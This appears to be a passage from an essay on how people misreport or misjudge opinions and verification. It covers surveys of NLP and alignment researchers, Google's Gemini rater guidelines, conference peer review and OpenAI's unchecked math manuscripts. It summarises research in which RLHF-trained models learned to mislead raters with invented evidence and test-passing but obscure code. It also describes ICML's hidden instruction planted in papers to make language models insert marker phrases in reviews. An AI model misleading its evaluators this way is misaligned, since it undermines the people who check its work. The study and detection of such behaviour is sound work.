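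Prominence could have had the same effect with scaling. In 2022 much of the discussion was about very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which few universities could have afforded to build. If enthusiasts for these models did most of the talking, an onlooker would have overestimated the field's enthusiasm. Pluralistic ignorance could have arisen this way without anyone misrepresenting their own views.

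The statement's wording may also have contributed to the misjudgment. It claimed that established techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". A respondent giving her own opinion might well have disagreed because of the word "any". When she predicted her colleagues' answers, she may have thought of a looser question, such as how many of them were excited about large models. Michael and colleagues argue that such ambiguities should affect opinions and predictions equally, but that assumes people read the statement the same way both times.

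They also warn that the opinions themselves may be partly signalling. Even in an anonymous survey, where it is safer to be candid, someone who thinks her field is too impressed by scale might push back by disagreeing with the statement more firmly than she otherwise would.

Misjudging colleagues' opinions can do harm even if nobody has hidden one. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she thinks the community doesn't value it and reviewers would reject her papers. If she is wrong, she has given up the topic to suit a majority opinion that doesn't exist. Michael and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

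### Paying for honest answers

Anonymity removes one reason to lie, but it gives nobody a reason to answer carefully. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method of rewarding honest answers to questions that nobody can check, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each participant answers a question and predicts how many people will choose each answer. A participant who chooses answer k then receives the score

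ln(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of people who chose k, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Each p_j is the participant's prediction of the share who chose answer j, and α is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. The first part is the information score, which is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The second part penalizes bad predictions and is zero only if they are exactly right.

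The information score rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose either 70% or 30% of a field agrees with a statement, and everyone initially considers the two equally likely. A researcher who agrees takes her own opinion as evidence for the higher figure and raises its probability to 70%, so on average she expects 58% of her colleagues to agree. A researcher who disagrees expects only 42%.

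The researcher who agrees knows that people who disagree will predict less agreement than she does, so she expects agreement to be more common than the average prediction. If everyone else is honest, her expected information score is 0.07 for saying that she agrees and −0.22 for pretending to disagree.

Prelec's result requires many participants who start from shared assumptions and treat their own opinions as evidence in this way. It also guarantees only that honesty is each participant's best policy if the others are honest. Still, the method could help with uncheckable claims, because the organiser never needs to know the right answer, and "I do not know" can be one of the options.

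For the statement about dubious science, 67% agreed and the average prediction was 48%. The information score for agreeing is therefore

ln(0.67 / 0.48) = 0.33

and for disagreeing it is ln(0.33 / 0.52), or −0.45. These figures are approximate because Michael and colleagues report an arithmetic mean of the predictions, whereas the formula uses a geometric mean. A geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic one, so the true scores can't be lower than these. The difference could be considerable. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the five bands, their arithmetic mean would have been 50% but their geometric mean only 39%, and agreeing would have scored 0.53.

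The respondents had no such incentive. Michael and colleagues gave $10 to charity for each respondent regardless of their answers, so the scores only measure how surprising the results were.

### Scaling since 2022

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used a similar comparison to look for correct answers as well as honest ones. Many people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg usually also know that others make this mistake, so they predict that most will say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than people expected, even if only a minority gives that answer. The method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer instead of the most common one.

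Michael and colleagues write that the method identifies correct answers better than a majority vote when only a minority knows the facts, and that its results in predicting the future have been positive but more mixed. They do not treat the surprisingly popular answers in their own survey as true.

The scaling question shows why they were right to be careful. The surprisingly popular answer was that scaling would not be enough, since 83% of respondents disagreed that it would, while the average prediction was that 53% would disagree. That gives an information score of about 0.45, higher than the score for calling most of the field's research dubious. Yet progress since then has favoured scaling more than most respondents seem to have expected. Half of them thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, but developers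 have since made large advances without such representations. By 2023, Michael and colleagues were wondering how views had changed. They mentioned GPT-4 and the gains from training on more data, but added that the best models also used newer techniques.

This doesn't prove that the 17% were right. The statement was about every important problem in the field, the deadline is the end of the century, and today's models also depend on training methods that were new or little used in 2022. Still, a researcher who read the results that summer would have had a more accurate picture of her field. If she then took her colleagues' scepticism as a reason to expect little from larger models, her expectations about the technology would have become less accurate.

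The Philadelphia example works because some people know the answer and also know what the others get wrong. Nobody in 2022 knew how far scaling would go. The people with the best evidence were probably those who had worked with the largest models, many of them at companies, while most of the respondents were academics. These academics largely could not check the claim about scaling, and pooling their opinions could not make up for the missing experiments.

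### Later surveys

In 2024 the technology company AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, for their own views and for their estimates of their colleagues' views. Its call for participants, *Survey for alignment researchers*, promised anonymity. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought that the alignment community did. Respondents also expected their colleagues to be more pessimistic than they were themselves about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. Most did not see work on AI capabilities as incompatible with work on alignment, but they expected their colleagues to see it that way.

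More than 55% of the alignment researchers wanted their field to be more multidisciplinary, but they expected the community to be lukewarm about the idea. This closely resembles the metasurvey's result.

The respondents were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. They correctly placed evaluations and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) at the top and theoretical work near the bottom. Perhaps this was easier because people can see what their colleagues work on, but learn their expectations about AGI only if they state them.

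These comparisons are less precise than those in the metasurvey. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that "the alignment research community as a whole" believed each statement, rather than predicting a percentage. If 40% of a community believe something and 60% do not, the right answer is unclear. "Somewhat disagree" might mean that a small majority reject the statement, or that the respondent is fairly sure that most do. The results can show that people misjudged which way their colleagues leaned, but not by how many points. Berg and colleagues suggest that a better survey would ask people to predict the whole distribution of answers.

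The sample may also be unrepresentative, since nearly all the participants came through a post on the online forum LessWrong. AE Studio also has an interest in the findings, because it wants to pursue neglected approaches to alignment and the authors cite several results in support of this.

Many larger surveys ask researchers only for their own views. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named a threat to human existence as the thing that most worried them about AI, and the paper contrasts this with the prominence of such threats in the media and in policy. The 3% figure is compatible with the metasurvey, in which 36% thought an AI catastrophe plausible, because people can take a risk seriously without it being their greatest worry. Researchers in the metasurvey also predicted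 their colleagues' views on catastrophe almost perfectly, and the contrast with the media doesn't show that researchers misjudge one another.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Michael and colleagues asked a different question, so comparing the two figures can't show whether belief in scaling has risen or fallen.

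In 2026 the research group CaML polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on questions such as whether current AIs can suffer. It had already put the same questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers and plans to compare the two groups' answers. One reader objected that he could strongly disagree or strongly agree depending on how he defined the terms. CaML says that many people it has spoken to have very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands. But it asked voters only for their own opinions, not where they think the community stands, so the polls can't measure how far voters misjudge one another.

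## Paid raters told to grade answers outside their expertise

The language researchers who took the 2022 metasurvey could say that they didn't know enough to answer a question. People paid to grade chatbots' answers don't always have that option. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had told the contractors rating its Gemini language models to stop skipping questions that needed specialist knowledge.

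A rater reads a user's prompt and one or more answers from a model. She scores each answer for qualities such as factual accuracy, tone and relevance, or picks the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters' judgements, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high marks from the reward model. They also add up the raters' scores to measure the chatbot's quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that companies use crowdsourced ratings to advertise their models as well as to train them. A rater who approves an answer is therefore endorsing it, although the public never learns who she is.

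### The Gemini instruction

The Gemini raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Under the old guidelines, anyone without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" was asked to "please skip this task", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarises TechCrunch's report. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were told to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

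Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background, who could previously have skipped a niche cardiology question. One contractor objected in internal correspondence that skipping was supposed to pass the prompt to someone better able to judge it.

Google did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment but later told Engadget in a statement that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were grading only what they understood. The company also mentioned FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had just released. The benchmark tests whether answers are accurate according to material supplied with the question, so it would not catch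 a cardiology mistake that a model made from memory.

Google's defence is partly convincing. Someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart disease is rude or badly laid out, and a rater who notes that they could not judge the medicine is giving an opinion only on the rest. The instruction did not ask anyone to pretend to know more than they did. But unless someone reads the note, the score looks like any other, whereas skipping the prompt would have produced no score. Google did not explain in its statement what happened to the notes.

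No reversal of the rule seems to have been announced. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes the change and does not mention any later change. The report draws on a survey and interviews from April to July 2025.

Google did have access to more specialised raters. In 2023 it began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, according to Business Standard, and Tom's Hardware reports that they needed a master's degree or a doctorate. Specialists help only if they receive prompts they can judge. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in specific areas of biology, but that people with and without doctorates now did the same work.

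### How a form turns ignorance into a verdict

Suppose a form offers only "pass" and "fail", and a rater receives 100 answers. She can't judge 40 of them and passes them all, perhaps because they read well. She checks the other 60 and judges 45 correct. The reported pass rate is

(45 + 40) / 100 = 85%

Of the answers she checked, 45 out of 60 passed, which is 75%. Only 45 of the 100 answers were both checked and passed.

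Even if she judged all 60 correctly, the true share of correct answers could be from 45% to 85%. The checked rate of 75% is a good estimate only if the model does as well on the questions she couldn't judge as on those she could. Specialist questions may well be harder, and if half of the 40 unchecked answers are right, the true share is 65%.

A more cautious rater who failed every answer she couldn't judge would have reported 45%, so the developer's figure can vary by 40 points depending on how raters grade such answers. It also can't be used to track progress on specialist questions, because the first rater will still report 85% if the next version of the model gets ten more of the 40 right, or ten more wrong.

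Adding raters can make this worse. Research teams usually collect three to five ratings per example and take a majority vote, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. If three raters each pass a random 80% of the answers they can't judge, the majority passes

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of them. The study that The Decoder describes recommends more than ten raters per example to capture the range of human opinion. If a developer hired eleven of these raters and still took a majority vote, they would pass about 99%.

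High agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem either, since two raters who both approve whatever they can't follow will agree on every such answer. More than half of 284 papers that evaluated long generated texts did not even report how far raters agreed, according to an analysis cited in *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times.

### Training a model on approval

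A model trained on raters' approval may learn to produce answers that merely look right. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024, using models with about seven billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

In the first task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. These raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers already knew the correct verdicts. They sampled 250 questions for each task and compared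 the raters' verdicts on answers from before and after RLHF, without telling the raters which answers came from which stage.

The reading model was trained with two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of people who compare models on the website Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that raters relied on simple tests.

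| Task | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the training, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although the models were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the raters' judgments became less accurate than chance. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests.

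In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and found that, during training, the software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could judge an argument only on how plausible it sounded. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off.

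Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer raised its reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not retest the other two settings or repeat the human study. The original researchers told them that the limited information was intentional, since real raters can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues object that the 2024 paper never mentioned this, but they still consider the risk plausible.

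The error rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The flaw does make the experiment resemble the Gemini case, because a reward model without the passage, like a rater who knows no cardiology, can grade only how an answer sounds. But when Chandna and colleagues also withheld the passages from the newer model's training, it stayed close to chance and didn't learn to trade accuracy for reward. Unchecked approval evidently doesn't always teach a model to mislead. If Google's statement about its algorithms is right, the Gemini ratings mattered more for measuring the model than for training it.

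### Experts and other raters since 2025

More recent studies disagree about how much expertise matters. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared clinically trained and lay raters of AI answers meant to give emotional support. It reports that agreement between experts on the three qualities measured was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, where 1 is perfect, while agreement between lay raters was only 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The two groups' figures use different statistics, so the size of the gap is approximate. The lay raters' average scores still tracked the experts' moderately well, at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, so pooling their judgements recovered some information.

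Raters with some knowledge of a field may also differ from those who know it deeply. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a language model's grades for research answers correlated better with near-experts' grades than with deep experts' grades. The deep experts seem to have had more specific expectations about how much support a claim needed. A rater from a neighbouring field could therefore feel qualified and still miss what a specialist would notice.

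By contrast, the three human coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) disagreed with the original expert labels no more than they disagreed with one another, even though they were not specialists in all the subjects. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% on texts on which the models disagreed. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that three communication experts also sometimes disagreed when they followed the same instructions as crowdworkers, and it warns against treating expert labels as ground truth.

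The type of task may explain some of the difference. A careful reader can often classify a text from what is on the page, but can't tell from the page whether a drug dose is correct. Replacing the rater with a language model doesn't remove the difficulty. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes guidance in which Google warns that such judges can favour longer answers and miss incorrect or unsafe ones.

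### Persuaded, careless or guessing

A rater who passes a wrong answer may have been sincerely persuaded by it, may not have read it properly, or may have known that she couldn't judge it and passed it anyway. Only the last case resembles knowledge falsification, because her grade implies that she could judge the answer when she knew she couldn't. Even then, she may not be deceiving her employer, who may have told her to grade it regardless. People who later read the average score are the most likely to be misled.

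Persuasion probably explains most of the rise in errors in the 2024 experiment. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Purely random guessing would have produced about the same error rate both times, though a rater who knew she was guessing could still have been swayed by how an answer sounded. On the reading task, raters also became completely confident in more of the wrong arguments. They had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence, since their bonus depended only on whether the verdict was right.

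The programming task paid raters differently. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence and $1 for an incorrect one, but $2 for saying that they were 50% sure. A rater with no idea could expect

(9 + 1) / 2 = $5

for feigning certainty, more than twice what she would get for admitting ignorance. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately discouraged the 50% answer and warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities. They also counted an answer of 50% as a rejection, so ignorance became a "fail" rather than the "pass" of the worked example.

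Even so, raters misled by the trained model's programs mostly chose 75% confidence instead of 100%. A rater who was purely guessing would have earned only $3 on average with that choice. Some people may express doubt even when it costs them money, or the raters may not have calculated the payoffs. To measure how often raters knowingly guess, a developer could ask them to grade the same answers again anonymously, with an "I cannot tell" option that pays as much as any other.

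### What admitting ignorance can cost

Ordinary raters may have more to lose than a bonus. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour. Twenty per cent said that several times a day they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and another 26% said this happened several times a week. The report's headline figure of 87% is less informative because it includes everyone who did not answer "never".

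Time limits make checking harder. Of the 69% who had target times, more than half said the targets were often too short to do the work accurately. One former worker described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the targets were too short, so some raters could still decline work in 2025.

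Only 14% of respondents found it completely clear what they had to do to remain in good standing, and 31% had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. A rater in that position can't easily tell whether a note admitting ignorance will count against her. But the survey's organisers did not ask how often people gave verdicts they had no basis for, and they recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances.

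Fortune (2025) quotes a leader of a team of super raters at GlobalLogic who alleged that workers who push for better conditions are "intimidated or fired". He was referring to discussions of pay and conditions, not the grading of answers. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, reports that contractors hired through Uber were paid better than in previous similar jobs, but that they also described opaque dismissals.

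## Conference reviewers who judge work they have not checked

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, such as the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Several volunteers read each submission, score it and rate their confidence in the score. Reviewers can therefore report a lack of knowledge as a number, whereas Gemini's raters could only add a note. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper. The conferences do not require experts to have checked the work, though outsiders may take acceptance to mean that they have.

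### What a score and a confidence rating assert

NeurIPS (2026) and ICML both use an overall score from 1 to 6. A 5 means a "technically solid" paper and a 6 a "technically flawless" one. Reviewers also choose one of five confidence levels, which the two conferences define in almost the same words.

| Confidence | What the reviewer asserts (shortened) |
|---|---|
| 5 | I am absolutely certain, know the related work very well and checked the maths and other details carefully |
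| 4 | I am confident, and it is unlikely that I misunderstood any part |
| 3 | I am fairly confident but may have misunderstood some parts, and did not check the details carefully |
| 2 | I would defend my view but quite likely misunderstood central parts, and did not check the details carefully |
| 1 | I am making an educated guess, and did not check the details carefully |

A reviewer can call a paper technically flawless and report on the same form that she did not carefully check the maths. Anyone who reads the form can take that into account when weighing her praise, but people who hear only that the paper was accepted don't know how carefully she checked it.

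Only reviewers who give a confidence score of 5 claim to have checked the work carefully, since the definition of a 4 doesn't mention checking. The scale also combines certainty, knowledge of the field and checking in one number, so a reviewer who worked through every proof but doesn't know whether the result is new has no accurate score to choose. Area chairs may not give the score much weight, because NeurIPS tells them to judge the quality of the review instead of the confidence score, which "may be more a measure of personality".

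NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read supplementary material, which can include the authors' code and data. Running the code is optional, and the organisers warn that nobody has vetted it for security. According to ICML, deciding whether a paper supports its claims "may involve verifying proofs". Neither conference tells reviewers to repeat experiments, which few could afford to do for a large model. NeurIPS reviewers who feel unqualified to judge a paper are supposed to tell the area chair right away, so they have an official way to decline.

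Someone else must then take the paper, and reviewers are scarce. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, just over four each (ICLR, 2026). NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and had 20,518 reviewers. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) admits that the existing reviewers may not be qualified to judge some newer topics. In language research, ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* reports 17,087 submissions, 62% more than in January, while the number of reviewers had grown by only 23%. The organisers responded by giving authors more reviewing to do.

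### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale and did not tell the reviewers they were taking part. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives the results of the second.

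| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

The committees in 2021 accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If each had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on

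2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) = 35.1%

of them, so the actual decisions were better than chance, though not by a wide margin. The 23.0% also counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. Researchers often complain that reviewing has become noisier as the conference has grown, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence of it.

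Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Area chairs could mark recommendations they would not mind seeing changed, and if these cases count as agreement, the 2021 figure falls to 16.0%. The conference did not share these marks with authors or reviewers, so an author might receive a plain rejection from an area chair who had privately reported being unsure. The public verdict then differed from the private opinion, but the area chair was not hiding her doubt from the people who made the final decision.

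The disagreement was sharper for 24 papers, on which each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The chairs later showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the answers, respondents called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by the original decision, and in only 7% they conceded that the other committee was right. The chairs received feedback on only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and those who answered may have been more diligent than those who didn't.

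Cortes and Lawrence offer an explanation for the disagreement. They split each score that a reviewer j gave to a paper i into three parts:

score = f_i + b_j + e_ij

The model divides each review score into the quality on which reviewers agree, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and her personal opinion of that paper. After removing general harshness or generosity, the variance was 1.28 for agreed quality and 1.27 for personal opinion, so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores with lower confidence. Hurried reviewers may have given authors the benefit of the doubt, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

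Two people can honestly disagree about whether a paper is important, so none of this shows that reviewers were insincere. It does show that even a committee's unanimous decision is weak evidence of what an equally qualified committee would decide. Agreement between the committees would not have proved their decisions correct. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers only by counting references would agree perfectly.

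### Whether reviewers follow one another

Reviewers first write their reviews independently, then read one another's and discuss the paper. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) reports that a randomised study by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, published in 2019, found strong social influence on experts' evaluations. Reviewers revised their opinions in light of other people's. A study of revisions can detect such influence, but the revised scores alone can't show whether the others persuaded a reviewer or she merely wanted to fit in.

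Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the first person to speak in a discussion sways the outcome at ICML 2020. They chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. They reversed the order for the other 789. Asking both reviewers to speak kept the participants similar in the two groups, so only the order differed. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

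The requests worked, in that the reviewers who opened the discussion had initially given an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If people followed the first speaker, the first group should have done better, but the conference accepted 21% of the first group's papers and 25% of the second's. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.122). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points in the second group's favour to 1 in the first's, so any advantage from having a supporter speak first is probably very small.

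The trial could not detect conformity to the group as a whole. All reviewers could read one another's reviews before the discussion, and if they move towards the average no matter who speaks first, scores will change in the same way in both groups of papers. The spread of scores shrank by about a fifth in both. The result is therefore compatible with Teplitskiy's, since reviewers may influence one another without the first speaker having any extra influence.

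Reviewers can come to agree more without judging better. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. After discussion, the two members of a pair agreed more with each other, but agreement between different pairs did not improve. If discussion had led reviewers to the right answer, the pairs should have converged as well.

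### Scores raised to end an argument

The chairs of NeurIPS 2025 noticed something closer to preference falsification. Some reviewers raised their scores "just to end back-and-forth discussion with the authors" but stayed silent or criticized the paper in private discussions with the area chair. According to NeurIPS, the likely cause was fatigue, because authors now dispute their reviews at greater length. The pressure came from the authors rather than from fellow reviewers.

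The chairs do not say how many reviewers did this, and they inferred the reviewers' motive from behaviour. The private discussion wasn't anonymous, so a reviewer could have exaggerated her criticism to suit a sceptical area chair. Still, few other observations of peer review compare what one person told two audiences about the same paper.

Reviewers at ICLR 2026 came under stronger pressure after someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. The organisers immediately began to receive reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, which left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. ICLR restored every score to its value before the authors had responded, stopped the discussions and assigned new area chairs, who had to estimate how each discussion would have ended. Restoring the scores undid changes that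 reviewers might have made out of fear, but also changes they had made because an author had convinced them.

### Reviews that may contain no human judgement

A reviewer who submits a language model's text as her own may have no private opinion of the paper to hide. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers broke its rules on language models. ICML had two policies on using models. Its *Intro LLM Policy* explains that reviewers declared which one they wanted to follow, and that authors could insist on the first. The review form also asked reviewers to affirm that they had complied.

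To catch violations, the organisers added a watermark to the submitted papers that instructed any language model reading the file to include particular phrases in its review. People then confirmed each suspected case by hand, according to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, an account by one of the area chairs. This method misses reviewers who deleted the phrases or never gave the file to a model, so the true number was probably higher than 398. But some of the 398 may have read the paper, reached their own verdict and used a model only to write it up.

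ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on all its reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. The organisers did not want to punish anyone for using a model to improve the wording of a sound review, so they left area chairs to decide whether a flagged review was bad. But an area chair who does not know the paper well may struggle to recognise that a fluent, plausible review is empty. For 2026, NeurIPS planned an experiment in which each reviewer could use an approved model for some papers and no model for others. The experiment may show how models change reviews, though a reviewer who adopts a model's verdict may simply be deferring to it.

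Authors have submitted unchecked text too. ICLR found that many submissions cited publications that did not exist or gave badly wrong details for real ones. It used software to compare references with bibliographic databases and the web. At least three people then reviewed each flagged paper, because the software also flagged legitimate references, such as papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. ICLR rejected every paper in which it confirmed an invented reference. The authors had vouched for sources they can't have read, although anyone with a search engine could have checked whether those sources existed. The rejections don't show how many of these papers reviewers would otherwise have accepted.

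### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A company representative had said that about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

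OpenAI had handled an earlier result differently. In May 2026 one of its models solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* says the company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it. Repeating that for hundreds of results would take a lot of expert time, and researchers cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* say checking them all could take years.

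Some people praised the results straight away. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic who called the release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history". Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who had achieved one of the results, related to the Riemann hypothesis, would win an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He was judging the result's importance, which a mathematician can do without having checked the proof. Nobody could have checked more than a small part of the collection by then, so anyone who praised all of it was largely relying on OpenAI's account. That would be ordinary deference, and there is no sign that these people privately doubted what they said.

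OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, about how to publish its AI-written mathematics papers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group said that the collection included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but has not endorsed the findings. Readers could easily mistake its advice on publication for approval of the mathematics, particularly because OpenAI mentioned the consultation when it announced the release. OpenAI also withheld the model's name and its prompts, although Tom's Hardware reports that the group had recommended disclosing them.

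In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". He was refusing to review the paper rather than finding it wrong, and the students who read Sokal's hoax did not have the option to refuse.

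The Association for Human Mathematics objected to OpenAI publishing hundreds of machine-written papers before people had checked them. It called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the association's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. One can object to publishing unchecked papers without taking a view on whether any particular theorem is true.

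All these reactions are public statements made in October, soon after the release. No one has surveyed mathematicians about their private views of the results, so it is unknown whether the praise or the criticism conceals doubts.

### What a Lean proof settles

OpenAI accompanied many of the manuscripts with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. The author states the theorem and its proof in Lean, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Lean should catch a sign error that invalidates an argument, like the one behind the three withdrawals. If Lean accepts a proof, a reader can know that the formal statement follows from its assumptions without trusting the author or following the argument.

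The formal statement may still differ from the advertised theorem. *ai math formalization*, a set of slides, defines formal verification as proving a system correct with respect to a formal specification, and somebody has to check that the specification is the right one. Suppose a company announces a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. A correct formal statement is that, for every number N, there is a number p such that

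p is greater than N, p is prime, and p + 2 is prime.

A careless translator might instead write that, for every N, there is a p such that

if p is greater than N and p is prime, then p + 2 is prime.

The second version is trivial. The number 4 always satisfies it, because 4 is not prime and so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a reader who saw only that the file had passed might believe that a famous conjecture had been proved.

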